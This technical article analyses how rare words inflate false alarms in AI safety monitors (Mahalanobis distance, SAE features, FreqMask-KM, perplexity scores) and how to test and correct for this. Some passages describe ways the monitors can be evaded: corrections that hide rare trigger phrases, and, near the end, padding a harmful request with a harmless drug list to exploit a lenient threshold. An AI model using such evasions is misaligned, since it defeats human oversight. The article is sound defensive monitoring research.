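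Ren and colleagues developed the method for data with labelled classes. They measured an input's distance from each class, subtracted its distance from the training data as a whole, and used the smallest result as the score. In one test with images, unfamiliar pictures differed from familiar ones mainly in the 120 dimensions with the most variance. The remaining dimensions added large, similar amounts to every picture's score, which obscured the difference. Subtracting the distance from the whole training set nearly cancelled those amounts, and AUROC rose from 0.750 to 0.811.

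They also tested the method on versions of BERT, with and without further training on the classification task. The detector had to recognise requests with an unfamiliar purpose in the CLINC test and unfamiliar DNA sequences in the genomics test.

| Test | Further training | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC | No | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| CLINC | Yes | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Genomics | No | 0.485 | 0.604 |
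| Genomics | Yes | 0.559 | 0.720 |

The method helped a lot on CLINC when the model had no further training, but it did not help after further training. Monitors are usually applied to models that have not been trained to classify the monitor's reference text, so the results without further training are probably more relevant. But an unfamiliar purpose is not necessarily harmful, and the tests did not vary word frequency.

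*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) extends the method to text generation, which has no class labels. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes many ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty, suggests using a large general collection, such as the web pages in C4, as the background. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* subtracts the background distance at every token before averaging. In that version, any cancellation for "apixaban" would happen at the token where the name appears.

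### When the background contains what the reference set lacks

A general background may not remove the effect of rarity. Suppose rare tokens in the two-group example make up 0.5% of the reference set but 5% of the background. The table gives the squared distances.

| Token | From the reference set | From the background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rare token (4) | 14.7 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
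| Odd common token (3) | 8.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Odd common token (−3) | 8.4 | 5.8 | 2.6 |

The subtraction lowers every score, but the typical rare token still ranks first by a wide margin. The difference measures how much more typical a token is of the background than of the reference set, and this token is more typical of the background.

The pharmacist has the same problem if the reference set is everyday chat and the background is the web. The prescriptions lie far from the reference set but fairly close to the background, because web pages include plenty of medical text, so their relative distance stays high. The subtraction works better for vocabulary that is equally rare in the reference set and the background.

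Making the two bodies of text more alike can also hide anomalies. If rare tokens made up 0.5% of both sets in the example, every difference would be exactly 0, so neither the odd common tokens nor the rare one would stand out. A relative distance cannot reveal an anomaly in any direction where the two Gaussians match.

### Conflicting results for a simplified version

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) tests a variant that needs no background text, called the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance. It takes the standard Mahalanobis distance from a reference set and subtracts a second distance from the same set, computed as if the numbers in an activation were independent of one another. With ordinary requests for help as the reference set, the variant detected harmful requests with a higher AUROC than the standard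 distance at every layer and for every model size tested.

Two studies from EleutherAI found the opposite. Johnston and colleagues tried a version in preliminary experiments on their Alice and Bob models, but it performed poorly compared with the standard distance and they did not pursue it. In their original version of the task, Mallen and colleagues computed distances on the outputs of probes. The simplified distance lowered the average AUROC for all seven kinds of probe, by 0.02 to 0.06. For one kind, the AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.71 on questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

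The tasks may explain the disagreement. Harmful requests differ from ordinary ones in subject and wording, while all the Alice and Bob questions within a task have the same format, so they have less irrelevant variation to subtract. Mallen and colleagues also worked with a few probe outputs instead of thousands of activation numbers.

These results provide little evidence about rarity in either direction. The simplified distance uses only the reference set, so it doesn't reflect whether a word missing from that set is common elsewhere.

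### Rare features that stand out by chance

An investigator looking at a suspicious transcript may want to know which SAE features are over-represented in it. The obvious measure is each feature's rate in the transcript divided by its rate in the reference set.

For rare features this ratio is very unstable. If a feature fires once in a million reference tokens and once in a transcript of 1,000 tokens, it looks 1,000 times over-represented. A feature this rare has a 0.1% chance of firing at least once in a transcript of that length, so if an SAE has 20,000 of them, about 20 would fire in any harmless transcript that long. All 20 would rank above a feature that normally fires on 1% of tokens and fires on 3% of the tokens in this transcript, although that threefold increase is much less likely to be due to chance.

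One remedy is to correct for the number of comparisons. An investigator can require that each result have a probability below 0.05 / 20,000, or 1 in 400,000, which keeps the chance of any accidental hit among 20,000 features below 5%. A single firing, at 1 in 1,000, fails this test, but two independent firings, at about 1 in 2 million, pass.

But features for drug names tend to fire in bursts, so one harmless prescription list would easily make them pass the test. Counting conversations instead of firings avoids this, though an investigator then needs several suspicious conversations rather than one.

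### Shrinking the estimates

Another remedy is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate based on little data towards a value chosen in advance, called a prior. Researchers often use a version for comparing the words in two groups of texts, which *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) sets out. Applied to features, it starts with *y*, the number of times a feature fires in the suspicious text, and *n*, the number of times all features fire there. The reference set has the corresponding counts *y*′ and *n*′. The method adds a small constant *α* to every feature's count, which amounts to what statisticians call a Dirichlet prior, and computes

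*δ* = log[(*y* + *α*) / (*n* + *α*₀ − *y* − *α*)] − log[(*y*′ + *α*) / (*n*′ + *α*₀ − *y*′ − *α*)]

where *α*₀ is *α* times the number of features. This is the difference between the logarithms of the feature's odds in the two texts. Dividing it by its standard deviation, which is roughly √[1/(*y* + *α*) + 1/(*y*′ + *α*)], gives a z-score. Small counts make the standard deviation large, so the division lowers the rank of rare features.

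The next table applies this to an SAE with 131,072 features, about 100 of which are active on each token. The transcript has 1,000 tokens and the reference set has a million.

| Feature | Firings in transcript | Firings in reference set | Plain ratio | z-score, *α* = 0.01 | z-score, *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Common | 30 | 10,000 | 3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

With the smaller constant, the common feature moves ahead of the rare one, as it should. With *α* = 1 the order is wrong again, because the transcript contains only 100,000 real firings and this prior adds 131,072 imaginary ones, spread equally over common and rare features. Adding imaginary firings in proportion to each feature's frequency in the reference set would avoid most of this distortion.

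An investigator can't read the z-scores directly as probabilities either. On a bell curve, a value of 4.9 or more has about a 1 in 2 million chance, but the true chance of this single firing is 1 in 1,000. The bell curve is a poor approximation when the count is 1. The 20 accidental features would all still score 4.9, and an investigator who trusted the bell curve would take them all seriously.

Repeating the comparison on separate data gives better protection. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* computed z-scores on two benchmarks and ranked each word by its lower score, so a word had to be distinctive in both. If an investigator required a feature to appear in two unrelated transcripts, the expected number of accidental hits in the example would fall from 20 to 0.02. However, features for a shared topic would still pass this test, since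 two lists of prescriptions would activate many of the same drug features.

All these methods make it harder for a feature that fires once to reach the top of the list. This is a problem if the feature responds to a trigger phrase, which an attacker needs to use only once per conversation. Averaging attribution over paired completions has the same drawback.

### Scoring only frequently active features

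A monitor can also leave rare features out altogether. FreqMask-KM, which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, works this way:

1. Collect about 206,000 safe texts and record the model's activation at the last token of each reply.
2. Convert these activations into the strengths of 16,384 SAE features.
3. Sort the texts into between 50 and 200 clusters with similar features, and compute each cluster's average, or centroid.
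4. Count how many safe texts activate each feature, and keep only the most frequent ones, between 25 and 400 depending on the model. This selection is the mask.
5. Assign a new conversation to the cluster with the nearest centroid.
6. Add up the absolute differences between the conversation's features and the centroid, using only the features in the mask. Flag the conversation if the total exceeds a threshold.

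The fifth step uses all the features, but a feature that never fired on the safe texts has no effect. Its average is zero in every cluster, so it adds the same amount to the distance from each centroid. A feature for a rare drug name or a rare trigger therefore has little or no direct effect on the score.

The table compares AUROC for FreqMask-KM, the same method without the mask, and ordinary Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters separately for the version without the mask so it could perform as well as possible.

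| Model | Features kept | FreqMask-KM | Without the mask | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 100 | 0.762 | 0.776 | 0.756 |
| Ministral-8B | 200 | 0.914 | 0.904 | 0.892 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 400 | 0.937 | 0.937 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3-8B | 400 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 50 | 0.900 | 0.781 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 25 | 0.856 | 0.766 | 0.901 |

FreqMask-KM beat Mahalanobis distance on five of the six models, though only slightly on two of them. On Gemma it was clearly worse, catching 26% of the unsafe cases at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 64% for Mahalanobis distance. The mask itself made a large difference only on the two biggest models.

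Chen and colleagues designed the mask to exploit sparsity. Similar texts tend to activate the same small set of features, so a detector can ignore most of the dictionary. They did not design the mask to correct for rare tokens, and they did not measure whether it does. The comparison with and without the mask is weak evidence on that question, because FreqMask-KM never divides a feature by its standard deviation. A rare feature that fires at a strength of 1 adds about 1 to the unmasked score, whereas an on-off feature with a density of 0.01% adds about 10,000 to a sum of squared standardised scores. Much of the protection against rare spikes may therefore come from not standardising, with or without a mask.

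The best size for the mask is also hard to predict. With 100 clusters, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.383 when the mask kept 25 features, which is worse than chance, and 0.915 when it kept 200 or more. GPT-oss-20B did best with 50 features, at 0.875, and fell to 0.748 with 200. Chen and colleagues chose the sizes by AUROC, which requires labelled unsafe examples, so a developer with only safe text could not choose the size this way.

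### What the mask leaves uncorrected

FreqMask-KM ignored rare features but still flagged unfamiliar harmless text, up to 92% of it on one model. An unfamiliar text can score high without any rare features if its common features are much weaker or stronger than usual. The detector also had to use those strengths to separate safe from unsafe texts, because within a cluster both typically activated almost the same features in the mask.

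The recalibration that reduced these false alarms resembles the frequency bands, but uses clusters instead. On LLaMA3-8B, a threshold that flagged 5% of safe texts overall flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe texts, and more than half in 7 others. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each cluster its own straight-line adjustment to the score, fitted to labelled examples. In clusters with few labels, they shrank the line towards a common one.

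This required 1% of the unsafe texts (about 3,100 examples), 1% of the new harmless texts (about 540), and half of the held-out safe texts. The false positive rate on the new harmless text fell to between 0.2% and 4.1%. It worked partly because the unsafe and new harmless texts were concentrated in different clusters. Half of the unsafe texts fell into 2 to 9 clusters and half of the new harmless texts into 1 to 3, with no overlap between these clusters on any model.

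However, the harmless texts used for calibration came from the same two sources as those in the test. A hospital that adds a few hundred labelled prescription requests might well solve the pharmacist's problem, but the next unfamiliar group of users could still trigger false alarms.

One compromise is to choose the most frequent features separately in each cluster, so that a cluster of medical texts could keep its drug features even though they are rare overall. Chen and colleagues also tried this, and on the five larger models the average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.904 for a single mask. Discarding rare features also conflicts with the matching experiments of Yang and colleagues, in which giving rare features more weight made SAE features useful, though only for matching one specific item with another.

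### Judging a token against its alternatives

Some monitors score text by how improbable it is under a language model, as the perplexity detector in Feng and colleagues' Swahili experiment did. A token can have a low probability because it is out of place, or because the context allows so many continuations that each one is improbable. After "My name is", for example, even an ordinary name has a low probability.

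Filip Graliński and colleagues proposed a measure called oddballness in 2024 to separate these cases. For a token with probability *pᵢ*, it is

oddballness = Σⱼ max(0, *pⱼ* − *pᵢ*)

The sum covers all tokens the model could have produced, but only those more probable than the actual token contribute. If 1,000 names each have a probability of 0.001, the oddballness of each is 0. If a token with a probability of 0.001 appears where another token had a probability of 0.9 and no other alternative was above 0.001, its oddballness is 0.899. A score based on probability alone would be the same for both tokens. In tests on finding grammatical errors, oddballness worked better than flagging improbable tokens.

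This correction requires the model's full list of probabilities at each position, which the model produces anyway. It needs no reference set or frequency counts, but it applies only to monitors that use probabilities, so it can't correct a distance or an SAE score.

Oddballness also removes only part of the effect of frequency, because the model gives common words higher probabilities than rare ones in the same position. Suppose that at one point in a prescription, 20 common drugs each have a probability of 0.04 and 200 rarer drugs each have 0.001. Each common drug has an oddballness of 0, while each rare drug has an oddballness of 20 × (0.04 − 0.001) = 0.78, although all 220 are sensible continuations.

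A measure called SLOR handles this case better. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) defines it for a sentence *S* of |*S*| tokens as

SLOR(*S*) = [ln *p*(*S*) − ln *p*ᵤ(*S*)] / |*S*|

Here *p*(*S*) is the probability the language model gives the sentence, and *p*ᵤ(*S*) is the product of the tokens' overall frequencies. The paper gives the example of two equally fluent sentences, one mentioning France and the other Tuvalu. The Tuvalu sentence usually has a lower probability because the name is rarer, and subtracting the second term compensates for this. If the common drugs in the example above are also 40 times as frequent in general text as the rare ones, all 220 get the same SLOR. A low SLOR would be the warning sign, because it means the context did little to make the words more probable.

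Results for SLOR are mixed, and they concern grammar and fluency, not safety. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that earlier researchers had found SLOR the best predictor of how acceptable people consider a sentence, but SLOR did not do well with the 2019 paper's own models. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), no measure separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUROC above 0.75. SLOR was among the best, but so was the plain average log-probability, which has no frequency correction. When two sentences differed only slightly, the same models gave a higher probability to the grammatical one about 80% of the time. Comparing closely matched texts seems to remove irrelevant differences more reliably than a formula does.

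Both measures can miss harm in positions where almost anything fits. If a model is listing ingredients and hundreds of chemicals are about equally probable, a toxic one has an oddballness near 0. Similarly, a dangerous word that suits its context perfectly gets a high, reassuring SLOR score.

### Matching corrections to monitors

The right correction depends on how the monitor computes its score. Showing reviewers both the original and corrected scores helps them spot flags that disappear after correction. Those flags probably depended on rarity, and reviewers can then decide whether the rare item matters.

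| Monitor | Suitable correction | What the correction may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Distance score for each token | Frequency bands, or the residual after regression on log frequency | Rare triggers that resemble ordinary rare words |
| Distance score for a whole conversation | Regression on average word frequency, or a background model | Misuse that stands out by its vocabulary; anomalies in directions where the background matches the reference set |
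| Anomaly score on SAE features | A mask of frequent features, with calibration for each cluster | Anything that only rare features detect |
| Dashboard that ranks features by ratio | Shrinkage and a correction for many comparisons | A feature that fires only once |
| Dashboard that ranks features by attribution | Averages over many paired completions | A cause specific to one prompt |
| Score based on the probability of the text | SLOR or oddballness | Harmful words that fit their context |
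| Trained probe | Harmless training examples with the same specialist vocabulary | Harm that only the vocabulary reveals |

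## Testing whether a monitor is flagging rarity

A team can test its monitor for rarity effects using harmless transcripts, the monitor's scores on them, and word counts from a specified corpus. The transcripts should come from the monitor's real users where possible. Reviewers need to check at least a sample for misuse, since a correct flag on overlooked misuse would otherwise count as a false alarm.

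### False positive rates by frequency band

The simplest test is to sort harmless transcripts into bands by word rarity and calculate the false positive rate in each band. For most monitors, the average log frequency of words, not tokens, is a reasonable measure of rarity. If one high token score can trigger an alarm, the frequency of the rarest few words may matter more.

Suppose a monitor flags 0.5% of ordinary harmless transcripts and 6% of harmless transcripts rich in rare words. With 1,000 transcripts in each group, the team would expect about 5 flags in the first and 60 in the second, a difference far too large to be chance. Reliably telling 0.5% from 1% would take nearly 5,000 transcripts per group.

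Transcripts full of rare words may also be longer, so the team should compare transcripts of similar length. In a test that varied the model's persona, *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that response length alone achieved an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama, and that probes beat the length baseline on only one of four model families.

### Rarer words with the same meaning

Different flag rates across frequency bands do not prove that rarity causes the flags, because texts with rare words also tend to have different subjects. A swap test keeps the subject fixed by replacing words with rarer or more common ones that preserve the meaning. Wang and colleagues instead changed the meaning of prompts and kept their structure.

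Each harmless text needs three versions. The original might ask when a class starts, the second version when it begins, and the third when it commences. "Begin" is about as common as "start", while "commence" is much rarer. The effect of rarity is the difference in the monitor's score between the second and third versions. Comparing the third with the original would also include the effect of replacing a word at all, which can make a sentence slightly awkward.

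Rare synonyms are often more formal, so a high score might reflect style rather than rarity. Swapping personal names avoids most of this problem. Changing "Emma" to "Ottoline" in a dinner invitation makes the name much rarer and hardly changes anything else.

The team should measure the average change in score as well as the number of new flags. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, only about 10 of 2,000 harmless texts exceed the threshold, so most swaps won't change the decision even if they raise the score. But if harmless scores follow a bell curve, raising all of them by one standard deviation increases the false positive rate from 0.5% to about 6%.

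The same swaps are useful on harmful texts. If the monitor misses these texts after their rare words are replaced with common ones, it was relying on the vocabulary.

If the team trains or calibrates anything on these texts, all versions of a text must go in the same set, either training or test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some requests in their original tests appeared in both sets, and that item numbers in some prompts were correlated with the labels. In a later study, they fixed the numbering and grouped repeated requests.

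### Frequency-matched controls

"Apixaban" has no common synonym, so a test that swaps rare words for common ones cannot cover the pharmacist's list. The team also needs harmless texts whose tokens are naturally as rare as those in the harmful texts.

Without such controls, a monitor that detects only rarity can look useful. Suppose 60% of the harmful texts in a test are rich in rare words, but only 5% of the harmless ones are. Such a monitor would have an AUROC of 0.775. If 60% of the harmless texts were also rich in rare words, its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

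Several kinds of text make good controls:

- Guest lists and class registers contain many rare names but have little subject matter of their own.
- Code combines invented variable names with common tokens in unusual sequences.
- Medical text has rare terms and a subject that overlaps with real misuse, such as poisoning.
- Less common languages contain words that are ordinary to their speakers but missing from the reference set. The Mahalanobis monitor in the Swahili experiment would have failed this test immediately.

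Texts in the same category can differ in how common their words are. A medical leaflet, for example, may use much more common words than a prescription list. The team should therefore match each harmful text with a harmless one of similar average word frequency and length, rather than only choosing a category. For a monitor based on SAE features, the team should match the densities of the active features instead.

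The most demanding controls also share the harmful text's subject. For example, a question about treating thallium poisoning can be the control for one about poisoning a colleague with thallium. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) cites work by Schwarz in which the AUROC of activation probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on pairs of harmful and harmless texts about the same topic.

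The test also needs harmful requests written in common words. A monitor that detects harm should score them higher than harmless prescription lists, while one that detects rarity will score them lower.

### How well frequency alone predicts the flags

The team can also fit a simple model to predict, from word frequency and length alone, which harmless transcripts the monitor will flag. If the model predicts well on new transcripts, rarity or something closely related to it accounts for many of the false alarms.

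AUROC can understate how strongly a monitor's flags depend on rarity. In the running example, suppose 5% of transcripts are rich in rare words and the monitor flags them 12 times as often as the others. A transcript's rarity band alone would then predict the flags with an AUROC of just 0.67, because most flagged transcripts still come from the much larger ordinary group. The team should therefore also report the ratio of the two flag rates.

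Published studies usually measure how well simple text features predict the *harm labels*, not whether a monitor is flagging rarity. Mishra and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts weighted by inverse document frequency, using the same examples as the monitors. It ranked harm better than the original version of Latent Guard, a monitor that reads activations, in all 15 models tested. *REACT* (2026) compares safe and unsafe continuations of the same prompt. There, a similar word-based classifier on the model's written reasoning achieved an AUROC of 0.966 and length alone achieved 0.826, against 0.698 for a probe on the model's activations. But the probe read only an early part of the reasoning, so the comparison favours the text classifier.

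When a word-based baseline performs well, a monitor could succeed through vocabulary alone, but it doesn't necessarily do so. Li and colleagues found evidence that activations add something. When they tested probes on an outside dataset without retraining them, the probes' AUROC was 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a word-based classifier. Predicting which harmless texts the monitor flags is a more direct test of what it responds to.

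### The controls used to test three recent detectors

Three detectors published in 2026 learn only from harmless text, so rarity could easily affect them. None of the papers describes matching harmful and harmless text by token frequency.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) has the widest range of tests. Its detector, T3, compares a prompt with its neighbours among safe prompts. T3 uses vectors from three separate text encoders and doesn't read the monitored model's own activations. In the main tests, the harmless controls came from general collections of instructions and conversations, such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, and the harmful texts came from other datasets. On six collections of toxic text, the better version of T3 had an AUROC between 0.963 and 0.994.

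T3 also achieved 0.996 on harmful prompts about code, but the controls were general prompts rather than harmless code. A detector that flagged all code would have done just as well. The tests in 14 languages have a similar weakness. AUROC was about 0.98 in every language, but the paper doesn't describe a separate set of harmless prompts for each one. Without harmless Japanese prompts for comparison, for example, high scores on harmful Japanese prompts could mean that T3 fires on Japanese text in general.

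Another test used attacks disguised as study questions, such as requests to explain a chemical reaction. T3 separated 46 of these from 250 general prompts with an AUROC above 0.98. The test did not include questions from real chemistry students as controls.

OR-Bench provides a fairer comparison, because its harmful prompts and its harmless but difficult ones come from the same benchmark. T3's AUROC on it was 0.911 or 0.934, depending on the version. But T3 had learned from 3,500 of the benchmark's harmless prompts, so this result shows how it performs when the reference set already covers the difficult cases. With the general reference set, T3 scored only 0.580 or 0.679 on XSTest, which is built around alarming vocabulary.

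Ganguly and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of harmless prompts flagged when T3 catches 95% of harmful ones, but the rates they report are probably the share of harmful prompts missed when T3 lets 95% of harmless ones through. Their OR-Bench rates, 22.17% and 25.17%, match 133 and 151 out of 600 harmful prompts, and no whole number out of the 1,500 harmless test prompts gives either figure. If the reported rates are misses, the false positive rate would be 5%, or 50,000 false alerts per million harmless transcripts.

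Two of T3's four measures also depend on which other prompts are in the same test batch, so the pharmacist's list might score differently in a batch of medical messages than in a batch of everyday chat. Without those two measures, the reported error rate rose from about 1–2% to 20–35%.

LatentBiopsy reads the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found the main direction of variation among 200 Alpaca prompts and scored new prompts by how unusual their angle to that direction was. The test compared 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench with two harmless sets, 520 other Alpaca prompts and 250 XSTest prompts. Across six versions of two small Qwen models, the AUROC for separating the harmful prompts from the harmless ones was 0.937 to 0.964 with Alpaca and 1.000 with XSTest.

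The XSTest prompts control for alarming words but not rare ones. The perfect result may also come from the format. XSTest consists mainly of questions and AdvBench of commands, so the final punctuation mark alone could distinguish them. The harmful prompts' angles also varied only about a fifth to a ninth as much as those of the harmless ones, and Llorente-Saguer suggests that AdvBench's shared template explains this. The tight clustering fits a shared template better than rare words, which would probably scatter the activations.

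The data for FreqMask-KM, the detector that scores only frequently active SAE features, come closer to a fair comparison. Chen and colleagues took their unsafe cases from BeaverTails, ToxiGen and HarmBench. Their harmless text included harmless examples from BeaverTails and ToxiGen and, for HarmBench, the model's own refusals of attacks. It also included mathematics, programming, general knowledge and instructions.

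Sharing sources makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising a dataset. But the test pooled all the harmless text, so it also compared toxic statements with solutions to mathematics problems. On HarmBench, the detector may have worked partly by distinguishing refusals from compliant answers. The controls also came from the same sources as the reference set, so code and its rare tokens were already familiar. Chen and colleagues later added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text, but the paper doesn't describe frequency matching for those either.

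All three detectors can separate the datasets they were tested on. We don't know how much of that separation comes from rarity, but matched controls could show this without any change to the detectors.

### What equal rates would change

Suppose the monitor in the running example reads 1,000,000 transcripts. Of these, 100 are bad, and it catches 80 of them. About 50,000 transcripts contain many rare words.

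| | False alerts, ordinary text | False alerts, rare-word text | Total false alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 0.5% and 6% | 4,750 | 3,000 | 7,750 | 1.0% |
| Both rates 0.5% | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

Before the correction, 39% of the false alerts come from 5% of the transcripts. Equalising the rates removes 2,750 false alerts, which saves about 460 hours if each review takes ten minutes. It also stops the monitor from flagging harmless users with specialist vocabulary 12 times as often as everyone else.

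Yet more than 98% of the alerts are still false. Even removing every false alert on rare-word text would raise the share of real alerts only to 1.7%. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could produce only 80 false ones, a false positive rate of 0.008%.

### When separate thresholds cost detection

The simplest way to equalise the rates is to set a higher threshold for rare-word text. The table above assumes that the monitor still catches 80 bad transcripts, which is true only if none of them score between the old and new thresholds. Chen and colleagues warn that operators who loosen a threshold to avoid false alarms will also catch less unsafe text.

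The overall drop in detection depends on how much of the misuse is in rare-word text. Suppose the monitor initially catches 80% of misuse in both rare-word text and other text, and that harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width. Lowering the false positive rate on rare-word text from 6% to 0.5% then cuts detection in that text from 80% to 43%.

| Bad transcripts rich in rare words | Real share of rare-word alerts, before | Total caught, before | Total caught, after | Real share of all alerts, after |
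|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 0.1% | 80 | 78 | 1.5% |
| 20 of 100 | 0.5% | 80 | 73 | 1.4% |
| 80 of 100 | 2.1% | 80 | 50 | 1.0% |

If misuse is no more common in rare-word text than elsewhere, the monitor misses only two more bad transcripts with the higher threshold. If 80 of the 100 bad transcripts are rich in rare words, as might happen with a monitor for chemical weapons, it misses 30 more, and the share of alerts that are real does not improve. In that case, before the threshold was raised, alerts on rare-word text were about six times as likely to be real as alerts on ordinary text, despite the much higher false positive rate.

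A fair comparison also holds the number of false alerts fixed, because any monitor can catch more bad transcripts by flagging more transcripts. Mishra and colleagues do this when they compare monitors with a model's own refusals. In the example, the team could spread the same 7,750 false alerts evenly by setting both false-alert rates to 0.775%. If 5 of the bad transcripts were rich in rare words, the monitor would then catch about 82 bad transcripts, but if 80 were, it would catch only about 56.

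To catch the most misuse with a fixed number of reviews, the team should therefore choose thresholds at which a transcript is equally likely to involve misuse in either group, rather than thresholds that equalize false positive rates. These thresholds may leave pharmacists with more false alarms than other users, and the team has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Setting the thresholds this way requires knowing how much misuse each group contains and how well the monitor detects it, but real cases are scarce. If a team has 20 confirmed bad transcripts with rare words and the monitor catches 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 56% to 94%. Invented attacks can add examples, but their vocabulary may differ from that of real ones.

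Attackers could also exploit separate thresholds. Someone who knows that rare-word text gets a more lenient threshold could paste a harmless list of drug names above a harmful request written in plain words. The team can test for this by adding such lists to known harmful transcripts and checking whether the monitor still flags those transcripts.
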